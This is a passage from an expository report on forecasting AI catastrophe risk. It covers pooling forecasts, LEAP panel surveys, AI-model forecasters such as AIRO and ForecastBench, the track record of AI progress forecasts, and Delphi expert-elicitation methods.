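When forecasters agree, the pooling method hardly matters. One very high forecast pulls up the mean, while one very low forecast pulls down the geometric mean of odds but barely changes the mean. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are. Neither kind of outlier has much effect on the median, which protects it against careless answers but also hides the views of a worried minority. If 60 panellists put a catastrophe at 0.1% and 40 put it at 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 8%.

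The mean is the natural choice for someone who thinks one of the forecasters is right but has no idea which. The Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians.

Forecasts can be pooled without a formula. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one AI agent reconciles several AI forecasts of the same event, and a statistical correction then counters the models' known biases. People can reconcile their forecasts through discussion. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. The company has an interest in that finding because it sells the work of superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments).

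### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast assumes that some other event has happened. For an outcome *A* and a condition *B*,

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

An official deciding whether to require a safeguard learns more from two conditional forecasts of disaster, one with the safeguard and one without, than from a single overall probability. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, biology experts and generalist forecasters gave such estimates for human-caused epidemics. Conditional forecasts also help to locate disagreements. For example, two people may agree on how dangerous rapid AI progress would be but disagree on whether it will happen.

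Conditional forecasts are easily mistaken for statements about cause. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a major AI disaster at 4% if a country passes a strict AI law and at 2% if it does not. The law itself may not double the risk, because legislators are more likely to act after a run of alarming incidents, and those incidents are also a sign of danger. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains the problem using elections and recessions as examples. He also passes on a partial remedy from researchers he spoke to, which is to add the background facts as further conditions and see whether the difference survives when only the policy changes. Ten yes-or-no facts make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to put to people but feasible with AI forecasters. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The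 Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI models on a strategy game, *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. A forecast is scored only if its condition is met, so at most one of the two forecasts about the AI law can be tested.

### Outcomes that nobody can score in time

Forecasts about 2100 may never be scored, and any scores will come long after people needed the forecasts. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it.

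One response is to look for near-term questions whose answers should shift the long-term forecast. Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and the probability that AI systems will pass some test of autonomy by 2030 at 20%. Their catastrophe forecast would rise to 26% if the systems pass and fall to 6% if they don't (consistent with the original 10%, since 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%). The test is informative because the two results would produce such different forecasts. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with trees of such questions about AI and calculated how informative each answer would be.

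Debate and short-term questions can do little to narrow disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI and sceptics spent time on each other's arguments, but their forecasts of existential catastrophe stayed roughly 20 percentage points apart. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one point. The two groups were much closer on a broader and slower set of harms, including large declines in population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave these a 30% probability over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave them 40%.

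Another response is to score people on something that can be checked now. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* presents a method of this kind, reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters predict one another's judgements. If the members of another group are careful, and nobody can coordinate with them, the best guess at their answer is probably the one the evidence supports. The obvious weakness is that the method does not penalise a bias both groups share. It also gives a forecaster with an unusual but correct view a reason to hide it.

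### LEAP's panel and the misreported 23%

LEAP has 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Another 60 participants are superforecasters, and about 1,400 are members of the US public, whose answers the organisers reweight to match the population. The organisers plan to run a themed survey every month for three years, repeating some questions to track changes of mind. The panel completed nine waves in roughly its first year.

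In the first wave, LEAP's panellists read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The experts estimated what percentage of LEAP's own panellists would, in 2030, pick "rapid" as the best match. The launch paper instead presented the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance that the world would most closely match this scenario, while a footnote described it as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid".

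Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal then worked out why the wordings are not interchangeable. For example, an expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance and think the panel is slightly prone to see progress as rapid.

| Question | How this expert would answer |
|---|---|
| Will progress be rapid? | 23% |
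| Will "rapid" be the panel's most common choice? | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 23% ≈ 37% |

The 90% is the expert's probability that the panel picks "rapid" if progress has been rapid, and the 20% is the probability that it does so if progress has not. The 86% and 23% are the shares of the panel that would pick "rapid" in those two cases. Using an imaginary panel of 57, titotal puts the answer to the last question at 35%. The weighted average is the right answer to that question because the organisers score it by squared error. Probably few respondents did this calculation at the end of a three-and-a-half-page question, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

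The Institute corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the design by saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but the votes can be counted. They added that the paper's main findings did not depend on this question, which was one of 18. titotal accepted both points and suggested asking for the plain probability alongside a scoreable question, which seems the better design. The correction does not establish what the respondents thought they were being asked, so the 23% is hard to use as either a probability or a vote share.

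Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario has robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Panellists who expected less progress than that had no option that matched their view, and the scenarios may have biased their answers upwards.

### Wave 8: expected impact and the date of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which panellists answered a question from wave 1 again for the first time. The question was how AI will rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to compare inventions. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

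Over nine months, the average expected level rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Because the repeated question was about impact, the comparison does not show whether panellists had come to expect particular capabilities sooner.

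They did give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The definition was a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote in the Institute's own summary instead defines AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. The outcome again depended on more than half of LEAP's panellists voting that AGI exists.

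The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, half of 80%, and it reaches 50% only between 2050 and 2065.

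AI progress almost overtook one near-term forecast during the survey. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model completes with 80% success, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The underestimate fits a wider pattern over the previous 18 months, which Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

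### Wave 9: the chance of an AI catastrophe

From 19 May to 10 June 2026 the panel turned to major risks. A catastrophe here means the death within five years of more than a tenth of everyone living when those years began, which at today's population is over 800 million people. Panellists gave one probability for a catastrophe from any cause and another for one that AI directly causes. They also gave conditional forecasts for a slow world, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the expert medians for an AI-caused catastrophe:

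| By the end of | If progress is slow | No condition | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times the risk under slow progress. That ratio holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act first.

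If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. Some panellists thought AI would play a part in almost every route to catastrophe, while others thought the risks that do not involve AI were also large.

Forecasters give much higher probabilities when the threshold for harm is lower. For an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, the median expert gave a probability of 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, would happen by 2035. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

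### AI models as forecasters: the Automated AI Risk Outlook

Surveying a human panel takes weeks, and panellists tire of long questionnaires. On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, the body behind LEAP, launched an alternative, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts. Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published figure is the unweighted median (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

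The ensemble consists of the four eligible models, at most one per family, with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists the first four as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Two are from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so their errors may be less independent than those of models from four different developers.

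On 10 September the models' medians were mostly well above those of LEAP's experts, who had answered similar questions in the spring.

| | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

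The models forecast a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in the next 12 months. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is halfway between the middle two, so three of the models must have given about 4.5% or higher. The mean works out to a little over 5%.

AIRO also includes conditional forecasts, in which each model predicts the best score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then repeats its risk forecasts assuming that AI does better or worse than that. The median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Applying that factor to the ensemble's 0.47% gives about 0.7%.

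The Forecasting Research Institute calls automated forecasting a supplement to asking people, and describes its first forecasts under different policies as preliminary. It says there is "some basis" for confidence in the models because one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the Institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment disputes that result. A benchmark can also score only questions that resolve soon, which excludes questions about a catastrophe in 2050. The models may find LEAP's published medians in their web searches, in which case agreement between their forecasts and those medians would be weak confirmation.

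AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms need particularly careful interpretation, because damage and illness count towards the thresholds as well as deaths. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or 220 billion dollars of damage, which equates one death with 2.2 million dollars. LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars equates one death with 2 billion dollars. A cyberattack that kills nobody but causes 150 billion dollars of damage would pass LEAP's threshold but not AIRO's. An accident that kills 60 people would pass LEAP's on deaths alone.

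## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

AI has usually progressed faster than forecasters expected. They have answered many shorter-term questions about AI, on test scores, company revenue and the dates of particular achievements, and enough of these have resolved to show how accurate the forecasts were. Nobody can yet score a forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

### The 2022 tournament

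Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered short-term and long-term forecasting questions and tried to change one another's minds, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

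| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 times. How badly these results reflect on the superforecasters depends on whether the four outcomes were independent or stemmed from a single surprise. If they were independent, the chance of all four based on the superforecasters' forecasts would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. Based on the experts' forecasts, it would be 1 in 500.

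But the questions were not independent, since general advances in language models helped with all four. If the Olympiad medal had guaranteed the other three results, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a 2.3% chance of all four. The tournament is strong evidence that they underestimated AI progress in those three years, but weaker evidence of a lasting bias.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants differed from the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50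 and the median expert $3.50.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Neither beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat the trend line.

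### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Only company leaders had mostly predicted faster progress than occurred, and not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

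Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but the best score had already reached 94% by September 2026.

Forecasts about original mathematics were further off. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7%.

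Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts by 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the start of that year. They expected unusually fast progress, and half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) score their own forecasts from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within a few years.

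| Quantity and date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Cybench score (cybersecurity tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified score (software repairs), mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
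| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The AI Digest's respondents predicted a higher FrontierMath score for 2025 than Todd predicted for 2026 in a forecast made eight months later. The respondents forecast test scores well because they expected fast progress, but even they underestimated revenue by almost half.

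*AI 2027*, by contrast, mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so progress expected to take a year took about 18 months. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%.

None of these is a random sample of forecasts. Todd picked his examples, and several of them are his own predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a different picture. It tracks 11 of the most prominent public predictions, of which five had been settled by September. The prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The other four all expected progress to be faster than it was, including the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions get more attention, so a list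 of famous ones will contain many that went too far.

### Why most of the errors lean one way

Forecasters start from base rates, and most technologies have spread more slowly than AI. The AI Digest's respondents often assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would be extraordinary growth for a large business, but it grew almost fivefold. Their starting figure was also outdated, though Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion.

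Trends in AI itself were also hard to extrapolate. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable given the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued, so the forecasts were too low.

People also misread percentage scores. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every four months, it reaches 64% after 20 months. Someone who saw it rise from 2% to 4% and expected two more points every four months would have predicted 12%.

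Scores cannot keep doubling as they approach 100%, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the steep middle part of the curve will overshoot. This may have happened with SWE-bench Verified. The best score was already 72% when many people answered the AI Digest survey, and some respondents argued that tests are usually solved quickly from there. Researchers replace tests that have become too easy with harder ones, on which models start near zero. Forecasters are therefore regularly asked about the bottom of the curve, where linear extrapolation gives forecasts that are too low.

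AI forecasters also have few comparable cases to learn from. Weather forecasters can study thousands of days and election forecasters hundreds of votes, but the rapid improvement of general-purpose AI has happened only once. When all the questions depend on the same trend, forecasters who misjudge it will be wrong in the same direction on most of them.

None of this justifies raising every AI forecast. The tournament's participants expected too much of climate technology, so they were not pessimists about technology in general. Forecasters also learn, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected his mistakes about the trend and the percentage scale at the end of 2025. If others have made the same corrections, their next forecasts could err in the other direction.

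### From errors about capability to errors about harm

If AI capabilities arrive sooner than forecasters expect, forecasters may underestimate the harm. The formula for misuse in the first section multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse leads to harm. If a forecaster gives a dangerous capability a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and it does arrive, the estimate of harm should be four times as high, provided the other two factors were right.

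In LEAP's forecasts, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 2% overall and 5% if progress is rapid. If experts have underestimated the chance of rapid progress, correcting that mistake would raise their overall figure to at most 5%, about 2.5 times as high. Any larger error would have to come from how they judged later steps, such as how people use the technology and how well society defends itself.

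There are few records of forecasts about those later steps, and their accuracy is mixed. Most forecasters expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Despite fast technical progress, public concern was lower than the AI Digest's respondents expected. They forecast that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

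Respondents were too optimistic about the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating in this area from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI attributes the error mainly to respondents who underestimated how much models could help people without expert training. But a company's risk rating doesn't measure how many people have been harmed.

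### What a short record says about rare catastrophes

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to believe. They compared each participant's score on the resolved questions with that participant's estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

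Skill at short questions may still matter. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, and the participants had similar scores, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest link. The questions also mixed AI with subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

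Even a much longer record would not settle who is right about rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent events a 0.3% chance, and another gives each a 3% chance. If the true chance is *p*, the probability that none of *n* events happens is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n$$

When the event in a single question doesn't happen, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second 97%, so the result is hardly any evidence for either. If none of the events in 99 such questions happens, that counts against the second forecaster, because the chance of this would be only 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5%, if the second forecaster were right. But if the first forecaster is right, there is still a 26% chance that at least one of the 99 events happens, which would leave the result unclear.

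If one forecaster gives each event a 0.3% chance and another gives it a 3% chance, it takes 208 independent questions to have at least a 95% chance of identifying the right forecaster, whichever one is right. If two or fewer of the events happen, the result favours the 0.3% forecast; otherwise it favours the 3% forecast.

| True chance | Expected number of events | Chance of two or fewer | Chance of three or more |
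|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.6 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 6.2 | 5.0% | 95.0% |

For forecasts of a global catastrophe, the test would take 1,040 years if each of the 208 questions covered a separate five-year period. Asking all 208 about the same five years would be quicker, but the answers would depend on the same technology and governments, so they would provide much less evidence than 208 independent answers.

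*The knowability of the future* covers about one million resolved contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price can be read as a probability. The prices were well calibrated across twelve subject areas and over periods from hours to years. This is good evidence that pooled human judgement is reliable for the kinds of event that markets cover. But no market record includes a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, so these records cannot show whether 0.3% or 3% is the better estimate of the probability of one.

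Smaller harms are easier to learn from because they happen more often. A forecaster who has accurately predicted the number of serious AI incidents for several years deserves more trust about next year's incidents. Trusting the same forecaster about a catastrophe also requires an assumption about how often small accidents grow into very large ones.

### AI forecasters on ForecastBench

AI systems can answer hundreds of questions in each round of a test, so they build a forecasting record much faster than people do. ForecastBench is the best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and similar platforms.

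*How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 update of the ForecastBench results by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench in 2028, the median expert predicted 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 2033.

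The gap between AI systems and superforecasters had largely closed by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on market questions, and its overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs (p = 0.41). This does not prove that the two are equally accurate, but the Institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

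Good Judgment replied that the humans in the comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly worked alone and hardly updated them. AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment added that many "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, need data more than judgement. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also reports an objection from participants in the LEAP survey that, with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually do well by luck.

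Later evidence at least partly addresses the complaint about old human forecasts. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs contests in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, using a score that is negative when the professionals are ahead.

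| Contest | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant. In July, Good Judgment said that professionals always won these contests "by a large margin", which was already out of date. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best people, changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

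Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus measured what forecasters added to those prices. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted the price unchanged. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

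Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price. The superforecasters' result rests on 39 people and 57 resolved market questions, too few to tell which of the two was more accurate. Because the superforecasters had also seen the prices, copying the price cannot explain why Cassi's system did as well as they did, but it does affect how far most models' scores carry over to other questions. ForecastBench rates accuracy on market questions on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Its own baseline models typically scored 68.1 when they saw the market price and 51.5 when they did not.

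The drop may be smaller for the leading systems, which have search tools that those baseline models lack. It still matters for forecasts such as AIRO's, because questions about disasters decades away have no well-informed market price. Alexander accepts that AI now equals or beats top forecasters on traditional questions, but thinks the main open problem is how quickly its performance declines on other kinds of question.

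Agreement between AI models is also weaker confirmation than it looks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three older models from different developers on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But it limits what averaging can do. If *n* forecasts have errors of equal variance *σ²* and every pair has correlation *r*, the error of their average has variance

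$$\sigma^2 \times \frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}$$

Averaging forecasts from four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error variance from *σ²* to 0.83*σ²*, or by 17%. Averaging four forecasters with independent errors would reduce it by 75%.

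## Delphi studies: expert judgement in anonymous rounds

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions privately, read an anonymous summary of the panel's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They can learn from one another, as they could in a meeting, but a senior or talkative person is less likely to sway the rest. Averaging their separate forecasts would cancel some of the errors but would not let them learn from one another.

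Researchers at RAND devised the Delphi method in the early 1950s. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The group consisted of four economists, a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in physical vulnerability. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and further rounds narrowed the range to between 167 and 360.

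The report stayed secret for ten years before *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) presented the method as a way to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. The highest answer was 100 times the lowest in the first round and about twice the lowest in the last. Nobody has been able to check whether the final range was any closer to the truth.

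### How the rounds work

The organisers first choose a panel. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend five to 20 experts whose knowledge covers different parts of the problem. In the first round of a classical Delphi study, the panel names the issues that matter, and the organisers turn these into a questionnaire. Most later studies skip that step and start with fixed questions.

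Each expert gives an estimate, ideally with reasons. A facilitator sends back the median and the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers). *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a procedure in which experts whose answers fall outside that range must defend or reconsider them. Anonymity lets people change their minds without losing face, and makes it harder to judge an argument by who made it.

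The rounds stop when the answers become stable, usually after about three. Stable answers may still be far apart, and Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to add rounds to try to force a consensus when experts have good grounds for disagreeing.

Suppose an assessor wants to know the probability that criminals using AI will put at least one hospital in a certain country out of action for a week or more in the next year. Five experts each estimate it twice.

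| Expert | First estimate | Main reason | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital IT manager | 2% | Hospitals keep backups and usually recover within days | 6% |
| Insurance analyst | 5% | Outages of a week have been rare | 8% |
| Police investigator | 10% | Gangs often attack hospitals, but mostly without AI | 12% |
| Security researcher | 20% | AI makes attacks cheaper, so there will be more of them | 15% |
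| Threat analyst | 60% | Gangs already use AI to write their emails | 25% |

The first-round median is 10%, with an interquartile range of 5% to 20%. The facilitator circulates these figures and the panellists' reasons without names. The threat analyst has evidently counted attacks in which AI only wrote an email, so the facilitator specifies that AI must have done a substantial part of the technical work. The threat analyst's estimate falls to 25%. The argument about cheaper attacks persuades the hospital IT manager to raise their estimate to 6%.

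The second-round median is 12%, with an interquartile range of 8% to 15%. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates has shrunk from 58 percentage points to 19. Some of this narrowing is real progress, because the threat analyst had been answering a different question. The rest may also be progress, or the experts may have drifted towards the middle, and only their written reasons can help to show which.

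### Policy Delphis, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's weights

RAND's version seeks a single group answer, which suits questions about a date or a quantity. Khodyakov (2023) more cautiously describes the goal today as exploring whether a consensus exists.

Some questions, such as how a government should regulate AI, have no single correct answer. Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi for such questions in 1970. Its organisers recruit people who are likely to disagree and use the rounds to bring out their arguments and assumptions. A policy Delphi that ends in disagreement can still succeed if it shows what the disagreement is about.

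The IDEA protocol (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") allows more contact between experts. They research the question and make a private first estimate, then discuss their differences openly with a facilitator. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

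It is unclear whether discussion makes estimates more accurate. Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments comparing Delphi with the nominal group technique, a similar procedure in which people estimate, talk and estimate again. The nominal group technique was more accurate than Delphi in some experiments, about as accurate in several, and less accurate in one. Delphi is cheaper, because participants don't have to be in the same place at the same time.

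Roger Cooke's method changes how much each expert counts. Experts first answer test questions to which the organisers know the answers. For each one they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers fall into these ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. For *N* test questions, the mismatch is

$$D = 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

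where *s* is the share of true answers that fell into a range and *p* is the share expected. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, have a mismatch at least this large. Here are two invented experts who each answered ten test questions:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
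| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Cautious expert | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.0018 |

Six of the ten correct answers fell outside the overconfident expert's ranges. Cooke's method multiplies the calibration score by a second score, which is higher for narrower, more informative ranges, and it can drop experts whose calibration is below a cut-off. If the two experts' ranges were equally informative, the cautious expert would get almost 400 times the weight of the overconfident one.

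Rowe and Wright recommend equal weights instead. Unequal weights are difficult to set in practice for AI catastrophes, because the test questions have to resemble the real one. The 2022 forecasting tournament found no clear link between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, so weighting its participants by accuracy would probably have changed the pooled estimate very little.

### Does agreement mean accuracy?

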